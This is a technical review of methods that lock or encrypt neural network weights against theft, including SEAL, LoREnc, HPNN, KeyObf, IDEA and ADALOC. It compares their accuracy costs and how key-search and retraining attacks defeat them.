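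An attacker with data can also train replacements for the missing weights, which changes the share an owner has to hide. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) measured this in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* for SEAL, a design for chips that keep the model in separate memory. An attacker could tap the connection between the chip and its memory, but encrypting all the traffic lowered the processing rate by 30–38% in their simulations. SEAL fully encrypts a few layers near the start and end of the network. In the other layers, it encrypts only the rows of weights with the largest total magnitude and the intermediate results that the chip multiplies by them.

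In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the attacker had 5,000 images, generated another 40,000 and used the working model to label the generated ones. On CIFAR-10 the unprotected models were about 94% accurate, and the black-box reference was 75% accurate. With 20% of the weights hidden, the retrained copy reached 80%, and with 40% or more hidden, it roughly matched the black-box reference. Zuo and colleagues chose to hide 50% because the partly hidden models also helped an attacker design images that fool the original. At that level, SEAL lowered the processing rate by only 5–7%.

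The 40% threshold may be too low for a more flexible attacker. The attacker in these tests kept every visible weight fixed and trained only the missing ones, and the researchers note that the fixed weights may have hindered the training. An attacker could instead start from the visible weights and adjust all of them.

### Removing the leading components

LoREnc, which Ahn and colleagues published in May 2026, hides a pattern in each table of weights. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simpler tables called components:

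W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component is a column of numbers, u, multiplied by a row of numbers, vᵀ, and by a singular value, σ. u and v each have length 1, so σ is the size of the component. The components are ordered from largest to smallest.

For example, let W have rows (5.28, 2.96) and (6.04, 5.28). Its singular values are 10 and 1, and its leading component has rows (4.8, 3.6) and (6.4, 4.8). The input (1, 2) gives an output of (17.36, 13.52). Removing the leading component leaves rows (0.48, −0.64) and (−0.36, 0.48), and the output for the same input shrinks to (−0.24, 0.32).

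LoREnc removes the first few components, usually four, from each table it protects. If W is the original table and L is the sum of the removed components, the exposed table is W̃ = W − L. Removing the first components changes the weights more, measured by the sum of squared changes, than removing the same number of any others. The change affects the whole table, but L takes little space to store. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, four components take about 33,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the 16.8 million weights.

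Customers get the missing components through an adapter, a small add-on that fine-tunes the model for one task. The adapter is a product BA of two narrow tables, and the fine-tuned weights are W + BA. The owner adds L to BA and splits the result into two parts. The larger part, K_B K_A, is the key and stays in protected hardware. The rest, B′A′, goes into the ordinary adapter file. The customer's device adds everything back together:

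W̃ + B′A′ + K_B K_A = W + BA

The result matches the fine-tuned model exactly, apart from rounding. The base model on its own stays locked, even for paying customers. In tests with 32-bit numbers, the perplexity of the fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3 models and the CLIP scores of five Stable Diffusion adapters were unchanged to three decimal places. On a phone, the timed part of Stable Diffusion took 0.22% longer with four components and 19% longer with sixteen.

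Without the key, the perplexity of GPT-2 and Llama 3 rises sharply, and Stable Diffusion draws shapeless images. Removing the first component does practically all of the damage to Stable Diffusion. Its CLIP score fell from 0.267 to 0.125 when LoREnc removed one component from each table, and was 0.132 when it removed 64. Removing the extra components helps mainly against retraining. Sana-0.6B, a more compact image generator, needed more components removed than Stable Diffusion. Its pictures still contained recognisable dogs and aeroplanes when LoREnc removed four, and these disappeared only when it removed sixteen.

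The method suits owners who have kept the base model secret. If the protected model was fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker can replace the missing components with the leading components of the public weights, which are probably very close. Ahn and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Selling different levels of accuracy

An owner can also decrypt only part of a model, so that customers who pay more get better results. Tian and colleagues designed their encryption for this. They encrypted 10% of the weights in the four VGG19 layers and sorted the encrypted weights into five groups by importance. The cheapest key unlocks the most important group, and each more expensive key also unlocks the next group. They did the same with 2% of the weights in three layers of DnCNN, which removes noise from photographs.

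| Access level | VGG19 accuracy | DnCNN image quality |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 10.00% | 13.61 dB |
| 1 | 65.41% | 20.12 dB |
| 2 | 78.65% | 23.23 dB |
| 3 | 82.58% | 25.52 dB |
| 4 | 87.33% | 26.58 dB |
| 5 | 91.24% | 28.35 dB |

Decibels (dB) here measure how close the cleaned picture is to the original, and a gain of 6 dB means the typical error halves. Without a key, DnCNN can make a picture worse. One noisy photograph fell from 14.15 dB to 8.91 dB.

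The levels are uneven because the groups contain equal shares of the encrypted weights but restore very different amounts of accuracy. The first group restores 55 of the 81 points that VGG19 lost, while each of the last three restores four or five. An owner who wanted evenly spaced levels would have to make the first group much smaller.

Tiered access also creates a new kind of attacker, a customer who buys the cheapest key and tries to reach the top level. This customer starts with 65% accuracy instead of 10% and has fewer false weights to find or retrain. Tian and colleagues tested only attackers without a key, and counted an attack as successful if it reached the lowest paid level.

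## What does a wrong or nearly right key produce?

Someone who copies a locked model without its key can try to guess the key. With a standard cipher, a wrong guess gives an error message or a model full of random numbers, and a key with one wrong bit is no better than a random one. But with several locks designed specially for neural networks, the model becomes more accurate as the guess gets closer to the right key, so an attacker can use the rising accuracy to find the key piece by piece.

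### A wrong key to a standard cipher

With AES-GCM, the tag check rejects a wrong key before the model loads. With a 128-bit tag, a wrong key passes by chance about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. A thief can write a program that ignores the tag, but a wrong key will then produce random bits, as it does with a cipher that has no tag.

Random bits make very bad weights. A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its rough size, and 23 fraction bits that set its exact value. If all eight exponent bits are 1, the pattern stands for infinity or for "not a number" (NaN), which marks a meaningless result. This happens to one random pattern in 256. Suppose each output of a layer adds up 768 products, a common size in small language models. The output is invalid if even one of the 768 weights is infinite or NaN, and the probability of this is

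1 − (255/256)⁷⁶⁸ ≈ 95%

In the common 16-bit format, which has only five exponent bits, one random bit pattern in 32 is invalid, meaning infinity or NaN. A zero input does not cancel an invalid weight, because zero times infinity is NaN. Each output of the next layer adds up hundreds of mostly invalid results, so practically none of those outputs are valid.

When weights are stored as 8-bit integers, all 256 bit patterns are valid numbers, from −128 to 127, so a model decrypted with the wrong key runs normally but gives meaningless answers. Its accuracy should be close to chance. A thief can still tell that the key was wrong without running the model, because trained weights usually cluster around zero, unlike the random values a wrong key produces.

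### One wrong bit

If only one bit of a weight is wrong, the damage depends on that bit's position. The table shows how a single wrong bit changes a 32-bit weight of 0.5.

| Wrong bit | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The last error has no practical effect, while the second could ruin every answer the model gives.

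Decrypting a file with an AES key that has one wrong bit produces only noise, because changing one key bit changes about half the bits AES generates, throughout the file. A thief with 127 of 128 key bits right gets the same kind of noise as one who guessed at random, and so cannot tell that the guess was close.

Some locks apply the key bits directly to the weights, without this mixing. *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) ties a model to one machine with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a component whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences. For each protected weight, the owner sends the PUF a random input and flips the weight's bits wherever the response has a 1. The same machine later gives the same response, which restores the weight exactly. A response with one wrong bit would leave one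 wrong bit in the weight. Authorised users could be affected too, because real PUF readings vary slightly and an error in the highest exponent bit could disable the model. The experiments used a simulated PUF.

Dorfmeister and colleagues encrypted randomly chosen weights in one layer of each of four small models. Accuracy fell sharply with 5% of the layer encrypted, and a model that classifies film reviews fell to chance at 10–20%. On two simulated copies of the machine, decrypting with the wrong PUF responses sometimes gave lower accuracy than leaving the weights encrypted. The researchers attribute this to wrong decryption encrypting the weights a second time. But if the responses are truly random, flipping bits twice makes them no more random than flipping them once, so the difference may be due to chance or to a bias in the simulated PUF.

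### Deep-Lock

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, built a lock from parts of AES. The program expands a master key into a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ. It combines the two and then replaces each byte using S, a fixed substitution table from AES:

locked weight = S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]

The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. Unlocking reverses the table and flips the bits again. If the user's key for this weight is k′ᵢ, the result is

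S⁻¹[S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]] ⊕ k′ᵢ = wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ ⊕ k′ᵢ

The table cancels out, so the bits that are wrong in the weight are exactly those in which the two keys differ.

| Data | Original model | Correct key | Average of 100 random wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.22% | 99.22% | 9.67% |
| Clothing | 90.99% | 90.99% | 10.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.78% | 77.78% | 9.97% |

Random wrong keys reduce accuracy to chance, but Alam and colleagues report no test of nearly right ones. Their effect would depend on how the master key is expanded. In the standard AES method, a change to one bit of the master key spreads gradually through the keys derived from it, so a nearly right master key would probably decrypt the first few weights almost correctly and scramble most of the others.

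Someone who knows a few of the original weights may also be able to recover Deep-Lock's key. Comparing a locked weight with its original gives that weight's key. If the program uses the standard expansion of a 128-bit master key, the keys for four consecutive 32-bit weights are enough to calculate the master key. An attacker could find four such weights in a public base model if the owner left some of its layers unchanged during fine-tuning. Full AES is designed to resist this kind of attack.

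### HPNN and wrong keys that still work

HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network, makes the key part of the calculation during training. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, store the key on the authorised chip and publish the weights. Each key bit K is 0 or 1 and controls the sign of a neuron's total, z, before the usual step that replaces negative numbers with zero:

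output = max(0, (−1)ᴷ × z)

If z is 3, the output is 3 when K is 0 and zero when K is 1. If z is −3, the output is zero when K is 0 and 3 when K is 1. The wrong bit therefore makes the neuron active when it should be off, and vice versa.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points. Li, Zhao and colleagues got very different results on larger networks in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They averaged accuracy over 16 random wrong keys for each model and key length.

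| Model and data | Original accuracy | Accuracy with random wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 98.1% | 27.6% (32 bits), 10.4% (64), 7.5% (128) |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.0% | 86.7% (32 bits), 49.9% (64), 16.4% (128) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.2% (64 bits), 95.1% (128), 94.9% (196) |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 98.7% (64 bits), 98.4% (128), 98.0% (196) |

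Li and colleagues gave each key bit only one neuron, and a random key has about half its bits wrong. A random 128-bit key therefore disturbs about 64 of the small network's 320 hidden neurons, or one in five, while a random 196-bit key disturbs about 98 of the thousands in ResNet-18. Chakraborty and colleagues' version probably made each bit control many more neurons, which would explain the larger losses. A long key gives little protection if it controls only a small part of the network, as in this ResNet-18, which a thief could use with any key.

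Li and colleagues also found the exact key, using a licensed device that the attacker could query but not open. The attacker already has the weights, so they can find an input for which one protected neuron's total is exactly zero. They then change the input slightly so that this neuron's total rises while the others in the layer stay the same. If the device's output changes, the key bit is 0; if it changes only when the total falls, the bit is 1. Where the attacker cannot change one neuron's total without changing the others, they replace its key bit with an adjustable number and train that number so that the model's outputs match the device's. They check each layer before moving to the next.

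This method recovered every key bit in all 12 combinations of model and key length. Recovering the small network's 128-bit key took 444 queries and 0.35 seconds, while ResNet-18's 196-bit key took 122,744 queries and 21 minutes. Training alone recovered only 54–59% of the bits for the two larger models, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, because wrong bits changed those models' outputs very little.

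### Searching for a key by watching the accuracy

An attacker without a licensed device can use labelled examples to search for the key instead, if accuracy rises as the key gets closer to the correct one. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a lock proposed by Rajendran and colleagues. The network reads handwritten digits, and its weights are all +1 or −1, so every key gives a valid model. Its layers have 512 columns, and each bit of a 256-bit key decides whether two neighbouring columns swap places.

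The attacker starts with a key of all zeros, sets the first bit to 0 and then to 1, and measures the model's accuracy on 5,000 labelled images each time. They keep whichever value gives higher accuracy and move to the next bit. This takes about 512 tests, while trying every possible key would take 2²⁵⁶. Basak and colleagues repeated the attack on versions of the network locked with 100 different keys, and also tried setting several bits at a time.

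| Bits set together | Tests needed | Share of key bits right | Recovered accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 85.1% | 93.47% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 1,024 | 85.6% | 93.63% | 15 minutes |
| 8 (10 keys only) | 8,192 | 87.0% | 93.92% | 59 minutes |

The original model was 96.45% accurate, and the locked one was 57.99% accurate. A key with about 15% of its bits wrong therefore gave the attacker a model only three points less accurate than the original. Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three protected layers. With a separate key for each layer, the attacker would have to find 768 bits, and each bit would probably affect accuracy less, but the number of tests per pass would only triple.

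For comparison, Basak and colleagues trained a new network on the 5,000 images and got only 59% accuracy. This is a weak black-box baseline, since simple methods can exceed 90% on handwritten digits with that much data. The experiment shows that the search can undo the lock, but an attacker with 5,000 labelled digits would have little need for the stolen weights.

Swapping larger pieces of a network lowers accuracy more per key bit. In *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) used each key bit to control one swap in every convolutional layer. With a 32-bit key, swapping whole filters lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points for ResNet-18, 22 for AlexNet and 62 for ResNet-50. Swapping single rows or columns within filters lowered accuracy by no more than two points with keys of up to 64 bits.

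Goldstein and colleagues suggest that some owners may prefer a small loss of accuracy, so that a thief does not notice the lock. Dorfmeister and colleagues also prefer an inaccurate model to an unusable one for this reason. But a model that loses only two points is still worth stealing unless the thief's customers are very demanding.

A key with more correct bits can perform worse than one with fewer. *LIPSTICK* (2024), a study of locked electronic circuits, gives an example in which one key bit controls whether an output is inverted, so a key with only that bit wrong can do worse than a random key. A neural-network lock could have similarly influential bits, and a search that sets one bit at a time could then settle on wrong values for the others. Basak and colleagues tested bits in groups partly to reduce this problem, but doing so raised accuracy by less than half a point.

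### Keys taken from hardware

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) derive cipher keys from a chip's properties. One key comes from the clock fingerprint, which is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The program hashes this count to produce an AES key, so a count that is off by one gives a completely different key.

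Each count is a 20-bit number, so there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates. There are fewer in practice because GPUs of the same design give the same count. For example, the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 both gave 4b85a in hexadecimal. A thief can therefore unlock the model by buying or renting the right type of GPU, or by trying a list of known fingerprints.

In tests on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the correct fingerprint gave the original accuracy of 95.4%, and wrong ones gave 10%. Clifford and colleagues estimated that guessing would take 0.3 seconds of processor time per candidate with ordinary AES, or less than four days for all one million candidates. But wrongly decrypted weights look uniformly random, which a thief can see after decrypting a few hundred of them. Checking only that many for each candidate would probably cut the search to minutes at most.

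Clifford and colleagues therefore add a step that makes wrong guesses harder to recognise. Before encryption, the program replaces each weight with its rank, so that a weight larger than 84% of the others becomes 0.84. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, much like random numbers. After decryption, a public table turns the ranks back into weights. A wrong key gives random ranks, which the table turns into weights of ordinary sizes in the wrong places. The thief has to run the model on test images to check each key, which takes 1.3 seconds per guess, or about 16 days for a million. If the owner fine-tuned a public base model, however, the thief could instead check whether the decrypted weights resemble the public ones.

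A PUF can supply a much longer key. When some GPUs start up, their fast memory contains a pattern of zeros and ones that differs from chip to chip. Clifford and colleagues cite measurements showing that this pattern can provide more than 256 unpredictable bits, enough for a full AES key that is too long to guess. The pattern varies slightly between readings, but AES needs exactly the same key each time, so the software has to correct each reading before using it.

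A third fingerprint, based on a chip's rounding errors, differs between GPU models and between software versions. An authorised user who updates the software could therefore lose access to the model.

### KeyObf

KeyObf (Song and colleagues, 2026) splits each correcting factor between the model and the user's key. It combines a standard cipher, AES-256-GCM, with a method of protection that tolerates more error. The cipher encrypts the user's share of the factors. The program decrypts this share, then multiplies it by the model's share to undo the scaling of the weights. With the correct credentials, accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 71.38% across six models, compared with 71.39% before protection. Average inference time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, almost entirely because of the scheme's other obfuscation rather than the key.

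With a wrong key or no credential, decryption fails and the program does not run the model, so there is no locked accuracy to measure. When Song and colleagues bypassed this check, a version of KeyObf without split factors worked normally, while the full version gave "invalid output". They report no accuracy figure for that output. The split factors restrict use but do not hide the weights any further, since an analysis tool extracted 48.9% of the weights from both versions. It extracted 51.6% for DynaMO and 97.76% for ModelObfuscator, two earlier obfuscation methods.

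Once past the check, an attacker does not need the exact factors. Song and colleagues changed all of them by the same percentage in a ResNet-56. In one layout, the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy with factors up to about 20% too high or too low. In a stricter layout, it did so with factors from 4.8% too low to 3.2% too high. Each factor lies between 10 and 50, so about 20 well-spaced guesses would cover the range of one factor in the stricter layout. With ten independent factors, trying every combination would take about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion, guesses.

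Song and colleagues needed only 2,000 guesses with a guided search, which tries a batch of guesses, measures the model's loss on 100 labelled images for each, and concentrates the next batch around the guesses with the lowest loss. Loss is more informative than accuracy because it can improve before any answer becomes correct. They ran three trials for each number of factors and counted a trial as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the original accuracy.

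| Secret factors | Guesses | Average recovered accuracy | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53, evenly spaced | 71.1% | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 68.2% | 3 of 3 |
| 22 | 2,000 | 63.9% | 1 of 3 |
| 44 | 2,000 | 52.6% | 0 of 3 |
| 88 | 2,000 | 7.2% | 0 of 3 |
| 352 | 2,000 | 1.9% | 0 of 3 |

More factors make this search harder, but 2,000 guesses are few for finding 352 numbers, and a thief with a copy of the model could make many more. Even with 44 factors, where every trial counted as a failure, the attacker recovered more than 50% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 1%. Song and colleagues also did not test an attacker who extracts enough of the model to calculate gradients, which would let the attacker adjust all 352 factors at once. All users of a protected model receive the same factors, so an attacker who recovers them from one copy can unlock every other copy.

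## What does the authorised user lose when the lock is trained into the model?

When an owner trains a lock into a model, authorised users usually lose between zero and three percentage points of accuracy, although in some settings they lose ten or more. A standard cipher causes no accuracy loss, because decryption restores the original weights exactly. With a trained-in lock, the same weights have to work with the key and fail without it.

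### Two goals in one training run

To train a lock, the owner adds a penalty to the loss that ordinary training reduces:

total loss = loss with the key + λ × penalty for working without the key

Training reduces the model's loss with the key, which keeps it accurate for authorised users. It also reduces a penalty that is high when the model gives good answers without the key. The constant λ sets how much accuracy authorised users may lose in exchange for a stronger lock.

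Designers define the penalty in different ways. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *EdgePro*, divide the training data in half. The model sees one half with the key and the correct labels, and the other half without the key and with wrong labels. Clifford and colleagues, who also use hardware fingerprints as keys, instead set a target ε for the loss without the key:

penalty = (ε − loss without the key)²

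The target for the loss without the key is ε = 5, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.7%, slightly worse than guessing among 100 classes. If there were no target, training could keep lowering the total loss by raising the loss without the key, instead of improving the model for the authorised user.

If a lock makes a model give wrong labels without the key, those labels must be irregular to protect it. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, tested SSAT, an earlier lock that trains a model to replace each class number with the next one when the key is missing. The model scored only 0.60% on CIFAR-10 without the key, but a thief can restore the right answers by subtracting one from each class number.

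### Scrambling the images with a key

*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) describes a method without the penalty. The model is trained only on images scrambled with a secret key, and the authorised user scrambles each new image in the same way. The model performs poorly on ordinary images because it was not trained on any.

The method divides an image into square blocks and scrambles every block identically. A 4 × 4 block contains 48 numbers, for the red, green and blue values of 16 pixels. MaungMaung and Kiya tested three kinds of scrambling:

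- **Shuffling** puts the numbers in a secret order.
- **Inversion** turns about half of the numbers into their negatives, as in a photographic negative, so that a brightness of 200 out of 255 becomes 55. The key records which ones.
- **Substitution** encrypts about half of the numbers, replacing each with a different number.

The table shows accuracy with the correct key, followed by average accuracy across 1,000 random wrong keys. The CIFAR-10 model is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet model is a ResNet-50.

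| Block size | Shuffling, CIFAR-10 | Inversion, CIFAR-10 | Shuffling, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.76% / 36.36% | 95.32% / 18.44% | 73.00% / 46.57% |
| 4 × 4 | 92.58% / 20.23% | 93.41% / 12.67% | 72.41% / 13.06% |
| 8 × 8 | 86.40% / 17.00% | 91.54% / 71.35% | 70.85% / 1.25% |
| 16 × 16 | 77.24% / 10.57% | 92.68% / 88.27% | 67.03% / 0.23% |
| No lock | 95.45% | 95.45% | 73.70% |

With shuffling, larger blocks give better protection but reduce the authorised user's accuracy more. Image networks first detect small patterns such as edges, and shuffling a large block destroys most of them. Accuracy falls by up to 18 points on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and by up to 7 points on the larger ImageNet photographs.

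Inversion stops working as a lock when the blocks are large. With 16 × 16 blocks, the network reached 88% accuracy with wrong keys and 89% on unscrambled images, probably because it had learned to recognise objects whichever pixels were inverted. MaungMaung and Kiya consider 4 × 4 blocks a good compromise. However, Xu and colleagues found that shuffling with blocks of that size lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on Caltech-101, which has only about 7,000 training images.

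Small blocks also allow few keys. A 2 × 2 block contains 12 numbers, so there are only 2¹², or 4,096, inversion keys. An attacker could try them all with about four times as many tests as MaungMaung and Kiya ran. Shuffling allows far more keys, because 12 numbers can be arranged in about 479 million orders.

For 4 × 4 blocks, MaungMaung and Kiya tested an attacker who starts with a random key and swaps two of its entries at a time, keeping each swap that improves accuracy on labelled images. After trying all 1,128 pairs, the attacker reached 25.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against shuffling, 37.44% against inversion and 80.97% against substitution. Substitution protects least well because the encrypted numbers carry almost no information that the model can use, so the attacker mainly has to find out which numbers the owner did not encrypt.

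The inversion result probably makes the lock look safer than it is. An inversion key is a list of zeros and ones, and swapping two entries never changes the number of ones, so an attacker who starts with 20 ones and only swaps entries can never reach a correct key that has 24. Basak and colleagues' search would not have this problem, because it sets each bit separately. It would also get a clear signal near the end, since one wrong entry in an otherwise correct inversion key lowered accuracy by 9.68 points on average.

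*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021), a later paper by the same two researchers, moves the shuffling inside the network, where the key reorders the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Authorised accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 94.83% and 95.39%, depending on the layer, compared with 95.45% without a lock. The choice of layer affected security much more. The swapping attack reached only 20.17% accuracy when the key acted after the first layer, but 89.30% when it acted in the last group of layers, even though the key there was eight times as long.

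### Adding the key after training

*An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (Iijima and Kiya, 2022) avoids the accuracy loss by training the model on ordinary images and adding the key afterwards. ConvMixer, an image network, first cuts each picture into separate patches and multiplies the numbers in each patch by a table of weights. The owner uses the key to reorder the rows of this table, and the user reorders the numbers in each patch to match.

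For example, a small layer with rows (3, −1) and (0.5, 2) turns the input (1, 2) into (4, 3). If the owner swaps the rows, the user has to swap the input values too, entering (2, 1). The outputs are then 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4 and 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, exactly as before. Someone who enters (1, 2) without swapping gets (6.5, 0).

The key can invert pixel values too. The program rescales brightness to run from −1 to 1, so inverting a value only changes its sign. The owner cancels this by changing the sign of the matching row.

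On CIFAR-10, the model was 90.46% accurate both before and after Iijima and Kiya added the key. Accuracy was 11.41% on unscrambled images and also low with 100 random wrong keys. The owner can issue a new key by rearranging one table, without retraining.

The method depends on ConvMixer dividing the image into separate patches. In a typical convolutional network such as ResNet, the first filters slide across the image in small steps and overlap several blocks at once, so reordering their weights cannot undo the scrambling. The protection is also limited, because in the tested model the key affects only 12,288 weights, leaves their magnitudes unchanged, and does not alter any later layer. Iijima and Kiya did not test an attacker who searches for the key using the model's accuracy as a guide.

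### Passports, EdgePro, EncryIP and IDEA

Fan, Ng and Chan introduced passports in 2019. The owner replaces some of a network's normalisation layers, which rescale signals, with passport layers that calculate the scaling from secret data. This data is usually the numbers that a trained model produces from a secret image. Passports reduce accuracy only slightly, but MaungMaung and Kiya cite 15–30% more training time and 10% more running time. They also cite an attack in which reverse-engineered passports gave 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Xu and colleagues tested passports on ten classes from ImageNet, the model was still 38.96% accurate without one.

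EdgePro, which Chen and colleagues designed for small devices, picks 5% of the neurons in each layer at random, fixes their outputs at secret values, and multiplies each layer's output by a secret factor. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.63% over twelve models, although the paper's abstract gives a figure of less than 1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the fixed neurons, but another likely cause is that only half of the training images have correct labels. Running time rose by 36.5%.

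*EncryIP* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the key to the model's outputs. The model learns to output a code of three numbers, which the user decrypts to get a label such as "cat". Many different keys can decrypt the same code, so the owner trains the model once and calculates a separate key for each customer. The owner can also train the model to answer a particular image with a fake code that decrypts differently under each key. The label that a suspicious service returns for that image then shows whose key it is using. The largest accuracy loss was 1.8 points, for a GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100.

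EncryIP's protection is much weaker than its use of public-key encryption suggests. The network learns one fixed code for each class, and separate software then randomises the code. A thief who has the weights can skip that software, show the network a labelled picture of each class and write down the codes. The tested keys were also easy to guess. For CIFAR-10, Mu and colleagues based the encryption on the prime number 11, so a key is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 10. Of the 121 possible pairs, 11 decrypt correctly, so a random guess works one time in 11, and the owner could give different keys to at most 11 customers. Larger numbers would make the keys harder to guess but would not hide the fixed codes.

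In IDEA, the key is a pattern of tiny, invisible changes that a small separate network makes to the input image. Xu and colleagues first train three versions of the model. One gives correct answers for images with the right key, another fails on ordinary images, and a third fails on images with wrong keys. They then train a new model to imitate all three. Across 16 combinations of network and data, accuracy for authorised users changed by between −1.50 and +1.77 points.

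Each IDEA customer gets a separately trained copy, so the model's owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer who leaked it. Xu and colleagues made ten copies of one model, and no copy reached 20% accuracy with another customer's key. Each copy needed 50 passes through the training data for the imitation step alone, compared with 200 to train the original model.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 where possible. The passport figures come from Xu and colleagues' tests.

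| Method | Where the key acts | Model and data | Accuracy without a lock → authorised | Accuracy without the right key | Work to make another customer's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passports, 2019 | Normalisation layers | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.58% → 93.07% | 7.82% | Train again |
| Shuffled 4 × 4 blocks, 2021 | Input image | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.45% → 92.58% | 20.23% | Train again |
| Shuffled intermediate results, 2021 | After the first layer | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.45% → 94.83% | 10.74% | Train again |
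| ConvMixer method, 2022 | Input image and first layer | ConvMixer, CIFAR-10 | 90.46% → 90.46% | 11.41% | Rearrange one table |
| EncryIP, 2023 | Answers | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.30% → 90.94% | 0.75% | Calculate a key |
| EdgePro, 2024 | Neurons in every layer | Twelve models, four datasets | Average loss of 1.63% | About chance | Train again |
| IDEA, 2024 | Input image | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.58% → 93.15% | 10.13% | Train a new copy |

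EncryIP's 0.75% is far below chance because a wrong key turns each class's code into a wrong label every time.

### Locks based on sparsity or numerical precision

Clifford and colleagues also train locks that depend on the arithmetic a chip does well. Some chips save time by skipping zero weights, and some are fast with 8-bit numbers. A sparsity lock keeps the model accurate at one level of pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) and ruins it at another. A precision lock keeps the model accurate in one number format and ruins it in another. Someone with an unapproved chip who runs the model in the forbidden form gets bad answers. They can get good answers by imitating the approved arithmetic in software, but this is slow.

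Authorised users lose almost nothing if the approved and forbidden forms of the model are different enough. With a sparsity lock, a ResNet-18 kept its 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the approved form and fell to 10% at a forbidden pruning level of 25%. When the forbidden level was only 5%, the two forms shared nearly all their weights, which made it hard to train one to succeed and the other to fail. At that level, a ResNet-50 in the approved form lost 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Flowers102.

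The precision lock worked between 32-bit and 8-bit formats. A ResNet-18 was 90% accurate in the authorised 32-bit format and 25% accurate in a forbidden 8-bit floating-point format. The lock failed between two 8-bit formats, where accuracy in the authorised format fell by 41 points to 47% and the forbidden format still reached 41%.

Clifford and colleagues timed OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to measure how much imitating the approved arithmetic slows it down. Imitating sparsity reduced its speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second, and imitating 8-bit numbers reduced it from 3,505 to 1,865. A thief might well accept half the normal speed. Nearly all processors can also handle 32-bit numbers, so a lock that forbids only 8-bit formats mainly makes a stolen model more expensive to run. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their locks provides security by itself.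 In some settings, adding random noise to the weights alone recovered much of the accuracy.

### Updating a locked model

An owner who fine-tunes a locked model can accidentally remove the lock, because training adjusts the weights to make up for the damage the lock caused. Wang and colleagues showed this in November 2025 by training a ResNet-152 on handwritten digits, locking it, and then fine-tuning it on CIFAR-100. With AdvParams, a lock that alters a few influential weights, the fine-tuned model was 87.01% accurate without the key and 87.35% accurate with it. NNSplitter failed in the same way, leaving the model 86.20% accurate without the key.

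The paper's own design, ADALOC, selects in each layer the 5% of neurons or filters whose weights have the largest total size. These weights form the key, and the locked file contains zeros in their place. When the owner fine-tunes the model, only the key weights change, so the locked file stays the same and customers need to download only a new key. After the same update to CIFAR-100, the model was 88.88% accurate with the key and 1.02% without it.

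The comparison favours ADALOC, because fine-tuning could change every weight under the older locks but only the secret ones under ADALOC. An owner could also reapply AdvParams after each update. This may require changing only a few dozen weights, but the owner would then have to send every customer the whole model. ADALOC's main advantage is therefore easier updates. Its key is still large, at about 3 million numbers for 5% of a ResNet-152's roughly 60 million weights.

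ADALOC requires no lock training, so authorised users of the first version get the original model. They can lose accuracy later, because the owner can adjust only a small part of it. On CIFAR-10, the updated ResNet-152 reached 91.26%, compared with 94.27% after full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe the results for language tasks as on par with full fine-tuning, but some are clearly worse:

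| Task | Model | Full fine-tuning | ADALOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (opinions in film reviews) | BERT | 92.66% | 90.56% |
| SST-2 | DeBERTa | 94.61% | 92.89% |
| TweetEval (opinions in tweets) | RoBERTa | 73.50% | 67.45% |
| TweetEval | DeBERTa | 74.50% | 66.20% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | BERT | 61.38% | 62.68% |

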